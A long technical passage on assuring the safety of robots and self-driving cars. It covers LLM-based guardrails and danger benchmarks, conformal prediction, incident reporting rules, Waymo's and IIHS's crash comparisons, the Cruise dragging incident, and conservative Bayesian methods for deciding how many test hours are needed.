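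The proof covers only the second stage. The remaining failures occurred because the language model did not write the right constraints, for example when a tool could also be a weapon. If it did not identify bleach as dangerous, the software would approve a plan to hand the bottle to a child. The constraints also depend on the map. In one trial, RoboGuard had no constraint about a person until the robot's mapping system detected that person.

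The planner and the checker also used the same language model, GPT-4o, so they could make the same mistakes about what is dangerous even when the checker does not see the user's instructions.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI models understand physical danger. Its benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0 from Google DeepMind, contains 319 written scenes and 287 generated videos based on American hospital injury reports. It also includes 164 images that test whether a model respects a robot's stated limits, such as the heaviest object it can lift.

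The leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely type of injury in an average of 92.3% of the written scenes. But the best models correctly judged how an action would affect the danger in only 74% of cases, and the models broke the robot's stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of the image tests.

A guardrail also has to act in time. For each video, the models estimated the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average. At 1.5 metres per second, the warehouse robot would travel 1.1 metres in that time, slightly more than its stopping distance. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally scored lower than large ones.

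Much stronger models released since then would probably score better. But even a perfect score on 319 scenes would support only a claim that the model misses fewer than about 1% of such dangers.

### From a benchmark score to a safety target

Suppose the warehouse company adds a learned guardrail that recognises leaking containers and other hazardous items. It recognises the hazard in all 300 test cases, so by the 3/r rule the company can claim with 95% confidence that the guardrail misses at most 1% of such cases.

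If such a hazard arises every 100 operating hours, up to one hazard per 10,000 hours could go unprotected. That is 100 times the company's target of at most one serious injury per million hours. Even if only one in ten unprotected hazards caused a serious injury, the injury rate could be ten times the target.

The same calculation shows how much the other test results could support:

| Test result | Highest miss rate consistent with it (95% confidence) | Unprotected hazards per million hours, if one arises every 100 hours |
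|---|---|---|
| 35 real-robot trials without a miss (Ravichandran and colleagues) | about 8% | about 800 |
| About 5 misses in 210 simulated trials (Ravichandran and colleagues) | about 5% | about 500 |
| 60 trials without a miss (DGUV Test) | 5% | 500 |
| 300 cases without a miss (illustration) | 1% | 100 |
| 30,000 cases without a miss (illustration) | 0.01% | 1 |

The misuse trials may be harder than everyday hazards, so RoboGuard might miss fewer of those, but the trials do not measure how many.

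Running 30,000 images through a model takes little compute, but the last row requires 30,000 cases that differ from one another the way real hazards do, and those are hard to obtain. A hundred variations on each of 300 photos would mostly retest the same 300 situations.

Someone also has to decide the correct answer for each case. For ASIMOV-2.0, five people rated each written scene and video, and Jindal and colleagues removed those on which the raters disagreed too much, keeping videos if at least 60% of raters agreed. That is reasonable for comparing models, but checking a miss rate of one in 10,000 would require answers that are wrong less often than that. Removing ambiguous cases may also remove those that a guardrail is most likely to get wrong.

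### What conformal prediction guarantees

Failure detectors produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing that threshold so that one kind of error stays below a stated rate. Suppose the warehouse company wants at most 5% of successful jobs to trigger a false alarm:

1. Engineers record 99 successful jobs that they did not use to train the detector.
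2. They note the highest failure score during each job and sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
3. They set the threshold at the 95th score.

If the next successful job runs under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places before, between or after the recorded scores. Only five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. In general, with n recorded jobs and an accepted error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

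The method works for any detector, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that it requires no knowledge of how the scores are distributed. However, the 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 jobs that the engineers might have recorded. For the set they actually have, the true false-alarm rate will usually be between 2% and 9%.

The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures, because the engineers used only successful jobs to set the threshold. A detector could meet its 5% limit on false alarms and still miss every failure. Rajaprakash and colleagues' detector has the same limitation.

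To limit misses, engineers would have to calibrate on failures. If they record n failures and set the alarm threshold at the lowest score among them, the chance of missing the next failure is at most 1/(n + 1). Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most one in 10,000 therefore requires 9,999 recorded failures, but the company has too few dangerous failures to learn from.

Conformal prediction can still make a large difference when calibration data are plentiful. Thumm and colleagues had plenty of data because every ordinary movement they recorded showed whether a predicted joint position was right. When they sized the spheres using the networks' own uncertainty estimates, 68 in 10,000 joint positions fell outside them. Conformal calibration reduced this to 1.6 in 10,000, and dangerous failures in their simulation fell from 24,722 to 4.

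The guarantee weakens when conditions change because new scores no longer have an equal chance of landing in each place. Suppose the engineers have somehow collected enough failures to calibrate for a given miss rate, and the scores of failing jobs follow a bell curve. New lighting then makes failures harder to recognise and lowers all their scores by one standard deviation:

| Miss rate the engineers calibrated for | Miss rate under the new lighting |
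|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.33% |

The stricter guarantee suffers more, with a 33-fold increase instead of a ninefold one. Nothing in the old calibration data would reveal the change.

Rajaprakash and colleagues try to prepare for such changes by including altered conditions in the training and calibration data. They add distracting objects, change the background and reword the instructions, then let the robot try the task again. On the first real arm, this raised the average F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54. They acknowledge that performance may still fall under changes they did not include, and that the method does not restore the formal guarantee. The warehouse company could use this method to calibrate for dim light and dusty lenses, but only if it anticipated those conditions.

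### Limited credit and a physical limit

The usual answer is to rely on the learned guardrail for only part of the risk reduction and to back it up with a simple physical limit. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for combining the two because checking a plan's wording does not show whether the robot can carry it out safely.

A modest claim is much easier to test. If the company assumes that its guardrail catches only 90% of hazards, 30 representative cases without a miss are enough to support the claim. It could also use 300 cases and allow up to 20 misses. If a hazard occurs every 100 hours, the guardrail would then miss 1,000 hazards per million hours, so other protections have to ensure that no more than one in 1,000 of these causes a serious injury.

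For collisions, a physical limit can greatly reduce reliance on the network. The arm that has to distinguish people from vehicles could slow down whenever a scanner detects anything nearby and stop completely when the network recognises a person. If the network mistakes a person for a vehicle, the arm is still moving slowly. But if the network is allowed to keep the arm at full speed, the same mistake removes the protection that a scanner alone would have provided. The company would then be relying completely on the network, regardless of the figure in its analysis.

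Better simple sensors can make the lower layer less restrictive. The Norwegian company Sonair has obtained performance level d certification for an ultrasonic sensor that monitors a three-dimensional space, according to New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*. In its announcement in All About Industries, the company presents the sensor as a layer beneath any camera or AI system. Such a sensor might detect the worker who leans out above the laser scanner's beam.

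However, neither a distance sensor nor a speed limit addresses the hazards that made a learned guardrail necessary. Bleach and hot pans can burn people even if the robot moves slowly and grips gently. The lower layer has to be a different kind of restriction, such as allowing the robot to lift only sealed containers whose barcodes are on an approved list. A barcode reader can enforce the list without a model that recognizes bleach.

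Suppose one hazardous item in 100 gets onto the list by mistake, the learned guardrail misses one in ten of those, and one in ten of the items it misses seriously injures somebody. With 10,000 hazardous items per million hours, this causes one serious injury, which just meets the target. But the items that get onto the list by mistake may be the ones that look harmless, such as bleach in an unmarked bottle. If the guardrail misses all of them, there are ten serious injuries. Neither the list nor the guardrail is a good candidate for the perfection that Littlewood and Rushby's argument requires, so the company cannot simply multiply their failure rates.

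A learned guardrail can still be worth fitting even if the company gives it no credit. If it catches nine in ten of the hazards that nothing else protects against, it prevents most of the injuries they would cause, even if nobody can prove the exact figure. The company has to check that needless stops don't cause new injuries, and that managers don't relax the barcode rule because the robot now seems able to identify what it is carrying.

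The barcode rule is practical in a warehouse because the company controls what arrives on the shelves. A household robot that could touch only approved, sealed containers would be little use in a kitchen. Its maker can either keep it away from the stove and the cleaning cupboard or rely on the learned guardrail for far more protection than 300 test cases can support.

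## What do incident and near-miss reports show?

Engineers discover some hazards only when a robot hurts somebody or nearly does. Suppose the warehouse robot restarts and bruises a worker who has climbed onto a shelf, where the scanner can't detect them. A single report of this would show the engineers that they were wrong to assume people always stay on the floor, and they could add the missing hazard to their list.

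Reports can also help measure an injury rate, but only if we know how many hours the robots worked. Suppose one maker reports 40 serious injuries over 80 million robot hours, and another reports 10 over 2 million. The first maker's rate is 0.5 serious injuries per million hours, and the second's is 5. A customer who saw only the injury counts could conclude that the second maker's robots are safer, even though their injury rate is ten times as high.

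An empty incident database is hard to interpret. It could mean that nobody got hurt, that nobody was required to report injuries, or that hardly any robots were in use.

### Who has to report what

In the United States, the duty to report depends on where the robot works. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) collects reports of severe workplace injuries, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects incident reports for medical devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects them for automated vehicles.

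| Agency | Who must report | What triggers a report | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA | The employer | A death, a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye | Robot working hours, lesser injuries, near misses |
| FDA | The manufacturer, and hospitals for deaths and serious injuries | A death or serious injury the device may have contributed to; for manufacturers, also a malfunction that could cause one if it recurred | The number of operations, and often the cause |
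| NHTSA | Companies that NHTSA has named | A crash above certain thresholds with the automation switched on | Miles driven, near misses, independent checks |

Automated vehicles have the most detailed reporting rules. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June of that year, a company must report a crash within five days if someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is struck. For self-driving cars, the five-day deadline also covers crashes after which any vehicle needs towing. The order applies if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't avoid reporting by handing control to a human at the last moment.

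Companies must report less serious crashes of their self-driving cars monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they must report a crash only if their car hit something or no other vehicle was involved, so a parked robotaxi that another driver lightly scrapes no longer appears in the data.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026), NHTSA answered fourteen comments on the order and left it unchanged. It declined to require mileage because it intends the reports as an early warning of defects, not as a way to compare companies. It rejected near-miss reports because they would create extra work for industry, and it rejected independent verification partly because checking would delay the reports. NHTSA can still demand mileage during an investigation, and it compares the reports with police records, news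 stories and complaints. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

Those are reasonable choices for finding defects, because an investigator who reads that a car drove into a flooded road can act without knowing the fleet's mileage. But the same choices leave the public without a crash rate for any company other than Waymo.

### Deaths at work and injuries in surgery

Larry Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national census of workplace deaths for cases involving robots and found 41. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of the cases. In 78%, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

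This is useful to a designer because, during maintenance, people enter places that a fence normally keeps them out of. But the 41 deaths do not show how dangerous robots were, because the census does not record robot working hours, and a keyword search finds a death only if somebody described the machine as a robot.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) looked at less extreme accidents and found 77 in OSHA's severe-injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and 23 involved mobile ones, which mainly broke people's legs and feet. The count is too low because OSHA's public file leaves out the many states that run their own workplace-safety programmes. The file also doesn't record hours worked, which are needed to calculate an injury rate.

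Incident rates are easier to calculate for surgical robots because hospitals and manufacturers count operations. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) analysed 10,624 reports made to the FDA from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In some malfunctions, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient, and others caused electrical sparks or unintended movements.

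Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated about 83 reported injuries or deaths per 100,000 operations from 2007 onwards, using estimates of how many operations surgeons performed. The rate showed no clear rise or fall. However, hospitals do not report every injury, and a patient can die during robotic surgery for reasons unrelated to the robot. The robots could also have become safer without the rate falling if surgeons had started using them on sicker patients.

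### Humanoids

The United States has no reporting order for humanoids like the one NHTSA has for automated vehicles. If a humanoid breaks a warehouse worker's leg and she is admitted to hospital, her employer has to tell OSHA, but might report only that a machine struck her. No one has to report it if the robot falls over without hurting anyone.

Manufacturers mostly publish working hours, deliveries and demonstrations. Agility reports 65,000 hours for its Digit robots but has not published a list of falls, emergency stops or injuries, so outsiders cannot calculate how often these happen. Outsiders sometimes learn of an incident only through a dispute. In November 2025 a former head of product safety at Figure, a Californian humanoid maker, alleged in a lawsuit that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure rejected his claims. If the allegation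 is true, engineers elsewhere could have used the information, since a robot that can cut steel can badly injure a person.

A useful record for humanoid robots would list every fall and emergency stop, with the software version, the load, the distance to the nearest person and the hours worked. Makers already need most of this data to improve their robots.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

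Self-driving cars have the best operating record of any robot that moves among the public, because Waymo publishes its mileage and has to report its crashes. Its 271.3 million miles without a human driver are still too few to compare death rates, but they are plenty for injuries. Waymo gives these figures up to June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
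|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage on non-freeway roads in the counties where Waymo operates. Crash rates vary within a county, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It doesn't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

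Waymo also corrects the human benchmark for injury crashes that are not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of all injury crashes. The correction raises the benchmark from about 2.56 to 3.77 crashes per million miles. Without it, Waymo's injury-crash rate would be 74% below the human rate instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those two comparisons do not depend on the estimate.

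The 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%, which is large even at the lower end.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, used a different method to compare the same company with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 crash records that companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off or without a real crash, which left 736.

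They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of the 736 incidents. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles.

That judgement makes an enormous difference to the result, as their counts for driverless Waymo cars show:

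| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with 4.06 for human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those a person would or might have reported | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only those a person would clearly have reported | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is an unfair comparison because it counts Waymo's smallest scrapes but leaves out those of human drivers. Dividing the raw number of reports by the mileage gives this row's result, which makes Waymo look more dangerous. Teoh and colleagues use the middle row. To check their judgments about which crashes were reportable, they looked for mentions of police involvement in the records, and found them for 68% of the crashes they judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest.

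For crashes that injured somebody, the two comparisons agree closely overall but not city by city:

| Place | Fewer injury crashes, IIHS (to 2024) | Fewer injury crashes, Waymo (to June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 81% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 76% | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 77% | 65% |
| All cities | 81% | 82% |

The IIHS figures for single cities rest on only two to seven Waymo crashes each. For San Francisco, the IIHS human benchmark, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from the choice of area, because the IIHS benchmark covers the wider urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars drive.

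This may also explain why Waymo had only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds in San Francisco by the IIHS count. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgments about which crashes people would report to the police may be another reason.

In the IIHS comparison, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times as high. Even if Waymo's cars were exactly as safe in Austin as elsewhere, they would have a 16% chance of two or more crashes in that distance. Waymo has since driven 21.1 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The early result was therefore probably bad luck, though the cars may also have improved.

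### Objections to the comparison

Critics say the average human driver is too easy a benchmark to beat. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that this average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the safety of today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It compares its cars with a model of an attentive driver in separate work on avoiding collisions.

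Teoh and colleagues consider both questions legitimate and add that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a car safe. The average driver is the right benchmark for deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries, because robotaxi passengers would otherwise share the road with average drivers or be driven by them. That benchmark is not suitable for judging whether Waymo could reasonably have prevented a particular crash.

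Empty cars also make Waymo's injury record look better, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS comparison, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody inside. Only 19% of these led to a reported or possible injury, compared with 45% of the crashes of occupied cars. Having fewer people in crashes benefits the public, but it doesn't mean the car drives better. Teoh and colleagues warn that the benefit could disappear if empty robotaxis add enough traffic.

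Pedestrian crashes provide a partial answer, because a pedestrian's injuries don't depend on whether the car has passengers. Waymo reports seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 94 expected from human drivers. The IIHS sample is too small to confirm this, with only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes. Its cyclist crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but the margin of error was very wide.

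Waymo's cars may also have driven on easier roads. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars keep to city roads the company has mapped in advance. Both comparisons leave out freeways for human drivers too, but in the IIHS data almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

Of Waymo's crashes, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Nobody has published mileage by lighting for either group, so these percentages don't show whether darkness makes a Waymo more likely to crash. TechSpot finds the difference unexpected because some of Waymo's sensors don't need light, but robotaxis may do more of their driving at night.

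Finally, both comparisons rely on mileage reported by Waymo, but only a very large error would reverse the result. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the IIHS reduction would fall from 68% to about 65%. Waymo's crash rate would equal the human one only if it had driven 16 million miles instead of the reported 50 million.

There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer ordinary and injury-causing crashes than human drivers on these roads. This evidence does not apply to other companies' cars, let alone to warehouse robots or humanoids.

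### Near misses as stand-ins for crashes

Near misses are more common than crashes, so engineers can collect enough of them much sooner. Engineers then need to measure how close each near miss came to a crash. A common choice is time to collision, which is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. If the warehouse robot is 2.5 metres from a worker and the gap is closing at 2.5 metres per second, the time to collision is one second, and it reaches zero when they touch.

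Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, offers a way to estimate the rate of collisions from near misses. Engineers choose a threshold, such as one second, and record how far below it each near miss falls. For a sufficiently extreme threshold, a wide range of processes produce nearly the same family of curves. The chance that a near miss falls short of the threshold by more than y seconds is then approximately

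(1 + ξy/σ)<sup>−1/ξ</sup>

Here σ sets the typical size of the shortfall, and ξ sets how quickly extreme shortfalls become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e<sup>−y/σ</sup>. With a threshold of one second, a collision is a shortfall of one full second.

Suppose the company's hundred robots record 400 near misses among the 40,000 people who step into their path in a year. On average, these fall 0.15 seconds short of the threshold. The following three curves all match that average:

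| ξ | Expected near misses under half a second | Predicted collisions per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 11 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 14 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 1.6 |

Engineers could hardly distinguish the curves using a year of data, even though the highest prediction is about 40 times the lowest. A count that averages 14 easily varies by four from year to year, and even with all 400 near misses, engineers could estimate ξ only to within about 0.1.

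The result can still be useful because the company's target allows four failed stops a year, and all three predictions are below that. The same data would not be enough to show that collisions happen less than once in ten years.

The method also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. This is plausible for a worker who walks quickly towards a robot that brakes a little late. It fails for the woman on the shelf, because the scanner cannot detect her. It therefore records no time to collision, and the log shows an uneventful restart. If a robot uses the same sensors to avoid people and to record near misses, the dangers it fails to detect will also be missing from its log.

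A humanoid's fall can be treated as a near miss if nobody is hurt. A fall in an empty aisle and a fall onto a person may have the same cause and differ only in whether somebody was standing there. Suppose a fleet falls 100 times in 100,000 working hours, and people are within reach 1% of the time. If falls are unrelated to where people are, about one fall per 100,000 hours will happen near a person. But if the robot tends to fall during emergency stops, and people trigger those stops, far more than 1% of the falls will happen near people. The maker therefore has to record where people were during each fall.

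### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over after side collisions, so it drove on for about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath.

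Pulling over was meant to bring the car into a safe state, and after most minor collisions it does, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may get hit again. But nobody had made sure the car would stay stopped when a person was underneath it.

Cruise had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver by then. When it recalled the software, it estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, Cruise had a 61% to 95% chance of driving 5 million miles without such a crash, so its earlier mileage was weak evidence that the hazard didn't exist.

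Counting near misses would not have helped much either, because time to collision measures how close a car comes to hitting somebody, and the error that led to the dragging came after the impact. Engineers could have found that error by asking when the command to pull over would be dangerous, as in the hazard analysis called STPA. They could also have checked minor collisions for cases where the software misjudged where the car had been hit.

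Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian. They described a human driver causing the accident and the Cruise car braking, which makes the crash look like bad luck. They omitted the most important fact for other engineers, that a fallback manoeuvre can injure somebody after a collision. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise stopped all driverless operation. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports, and in a separate criminal case it admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

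The omission also makes Cruise's other reports harder to trust. Teoh and colleagues had to judge 141 Cruise incidents largely from company-written descriptions. Nearly all the descriptions in their data, from every company, had some text blacked out, and a few were blacked out completely. The current order still lets companies ask NHTSA to keep parts of the description confidential. According to NHTSA's data page, companies sometimes gave the wrong type of automation in earlier reports, confusing driver assistance with full self-driving.

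Large fines discourage false reports only if somebody finds out. In the Cruise case, the car's video showed the dragging, and officials eventually saw it. A warehouse company that wants to learn from its robots' accidents could require the maker to keep the sensor data from every contact with a person and give an outside investigator access to the original recordings.

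## How much should test hours add to confidence in a design?

Under the 3/r rule, a warehouse robot needs 3 million hours without a serious injury, however careful the team that built it. The calculation leaves out all the evidence about the design from hazard analysis, proofs and simulations. With Bayesian inference, an assessor can start from that evidence and then use the operating hours to raise or lower her confidence in the design.

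### Updating a belief with injury-free hours

Suppose the assessor thinks the robot has one of two injury rates. If the design is sound, the robot seriously injures one person per 10 million hours. If the design has a flaw, the rate is just over the company's limit of one per million hours. After studying the design, she is 90% confident that it is sound, so the odds are 9 to 1.

The robots then work for 830,000 hours without seriously injuring anyone. A sound design has a 92% chance of such a record and a flawed one has a 44% chance, so the record is 2.11 times as likely if the design is sound. By Bayes' theorem, she multiplies her odds that the design is sound by 2.11, which raises them from 9:1 to 19:1, or 95% confidence.

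In practice, the rate could have any value, so the assessor needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every range of rates before the test. Statisticians often choose a curve that makes the calculation easy. Updating an exponential curve after an injury-free test, for example, takes only one addition. Suppose she picks the exponential curve that gives a 90% chance of a rate no higher than one in 10 million hours. The same curve gives a chance of only one in 10 billion that the rate is above one in a million. Before the robot has worked for an hour, she would be 99.99999999% confident that it meets the target, but that confidence would come from the shape of the curve rather than from any evidence she had.

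When failures are common, the data soon correct a badly chosen curve. But Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the result stays very sensitive to the curve when there are few or no failures.

### The least favourable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs she can defend. For example, she might say only that she is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10 million hours. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the calculation uses the one that leaves her with the least confidence in the design after the test. The method goes back to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011).

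Let θ be her prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let p be the higher rate that she wants to rule out. If nobody is seriously injured in T hours, the least favourable prior has two parts:

- All of θ sits exactly at ε. Of the rates she has vouched for, this one gives the robot the smallest chance of getting through the test.
- All of the remaining 1 − θ sits just above p. A robot there breaks the claim, but by so little that it has the best chance of passing anyway.

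Her confidence in the claim after the test is then at least

C = θe<sup>−εT</sup> / (θe<sup>−εT</sup> + (1 − θ)e<sup>−pT</sup>)

Solving for T gives

T = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

For 95% confidence, with θ at 0.9, this is ln(19/9) divided by 0.9 per million hours, or 830,000 hours. The example with two injury rates was therefore already the worst case. Other starting points give very different answers:

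| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10 million hours | Injury-free hours needed for 95% confidence in at most 1 in a million | Time for a hundred robots |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | None |
| 90% | 830,000 | 2.1 years |
| 50% | 3.27 million | 8.2 years |
| 10% | 5.71 million | 14.3 years |
| No prior (3/r rule) | 3 million | 7.5 years |

Most of the increase in the assessor's confidence comes from the design evidence. If it raises her confidence from 50% to 90% before the test, it saves 2.44 million test hours, about three times the 830,000 that the robots still have to complete. Without that evidence, those 830,000 hours would raise her confidence from 50% to only 68%.

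However long the robots work, she can also never claim a failure rate below the one in 10 million hours she stated at the start. The least favourable prior keeps θ at that value.

If someone is injured during the test, she needs far more hours than the injury-free table shows. Suppose one person is injured, and she is certain that no such robot could average fewer than one serious injury per billion hours. She then needs 7.7 million hours in total, compared with 4.74 million for the test without a prior. Her 90% confidence may be that the robot is nearly perfect. Such a robot would hardly ever injure anyone, so one injury is strong evidence that she was wrong about the design.

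The least favourable prior also depends on what she wants to calculate. After 10,000 injury-free hours, her expected injury rate could still be as high as 4 per million hours. If she reused the prior from the calculation above, which puts all her doubt just above one per million, she would get 0.19 per million. Zhao and colleagues note that this kind of error always makes the robot look safer than her evidence justifies.

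### What the method makes feasible for self-driving cars

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's comparison of death rates, which required 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

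Such strong prior confidence would have to come from something like a simple safety channel that engineers can verify by conventional means. The 69-million-mile figure also applies only if nobody dies. In the 2020 study, after a single death, a company needs 3.9 billion miles to claim a death rate about 60% below the human one. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, it would need 1.15 billion.

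Looser targets can be tested in practice. For vehicles on farms or industrial sites, the researchers considered a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 miles. Starting from 90% confidence that the rate is at most one per 10,000 miles, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles would be enough to support that claim.

Researchers fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over. They recommend using the models' forecasts to plan tests but warn against treating them as evidence of safety, partly because a company could reduce takeovers without making its cars safer.

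### Logs that do not distinguish a missed danger from a false alarm

The same method works for a monitor's decisions, which are much more frequent than injuries. A monitor can miss a danger or stop the robot needlessly, and a log may record only that the monitor was wrong, not which of these errors it made. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated how much confidence such a log can support.

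The missing labels make a difference only if the monitor made an error, and one error is enough. As an invented example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the monitor makes at most one error of either kind in 100,000 decisions, and certain that it makes at least one in a million. She wants to claim that it makes at most one in 10,000, and the log contains one unlabelled error. Using the least favourable prior, she reaches 95% confidence in that claim after about 54,000 decisions.

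An engineer then watches the recording and finds that the error was a false alarm. After that, no number of correct decisions will be enough to give confidence that the monitor is good. The assessor has not said how a good monitor's errors divide between missed dangers and false alarms, so the least favourable prior can be one in which they are all missed dangers. Under that prior, a single false alarm proves that the monitor is not good. Before the error was labelled, it could have been a missed danger, so the monitor could still have been good.

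The less detailed log therefore supported the stronger claim, even though she used the least favourable prior both times. That prior made her cautious about the design but not about the missing label. To correct this, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every way the errors could divide and keeping the lowest confidence.

She can also look for evidence that even good monitors make some errors of each kind. With that evidence, she can recover from an error, but it may take a long time. In one of their examples, the monitor needed about 1,000 times as many further correct decisions as estimated from the unlabelled log.

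Labelling the errors also takes work. If the robot stops and nobody is hurt, the recording does not show whether the stop was necessary, because stopping changed what happened next. Engineers have to simulate what the robot would have done if it had not stopped. Salako and Muhammad assume that the engineers simulate this correctly.

### Letting a small fleet earn a larger one

The company can begin with a few robots and add more as their safety record improves. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose keeping each stage small enough that its risk is acceptable, and using its safe operation as evidence to support the next stage.

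Confidence in new aircraft is already built in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights, while the tests before certification might include only about 1,000. Those tests could not support a claim about every flight the type will ever make. Together with the design evidence, they may support a claim about the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. Experience from those six months then supports a claim about a larger fleet.

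The warehouse company can use the same kind of calculation. Suppose the assessor is again 90% confident in a rate of at most one in 10 million hours and makes no claim about the other 10%:

| Stage | Highest chance of a serious injury during the stage |
|---|---|
| First 1,000 hours | 10% |
| Next 1,000 hours, if the first were injury-free | 2.6% |
| Next 10,000 hours instead | 7.4% |

Making the first stage shorter doesn't reduce the 10%, because she hasn't ruled out that a robot will hurt somebody on its first day. So the company needs extra protection at the start, such as a lower speed or a supervisor with a stop button. But hours at low speed are weak evidence of safety at full speed, so the company has to treat removing the protection as another stage.

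Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that a self-driving car may turn out to be more dangerous than expected. They think the net risk may still be tolerable if the car's expected safety is acceptable and feedback after deployment quickly reduces the uncertainty. The people near the first vehicles bear most of that risk, so the argument is convincing only if the company stops expanding the deployment when something goes wrong.

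### Counting hours from somewhere else

A "proven in use" claim relies on a product's existing record elsewhere. IEC's general standard gives guidance on such claims for software. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) object to developers who simply plug in their operating hours. In their example, a client has about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, and SIL 3 would require only 30 million.

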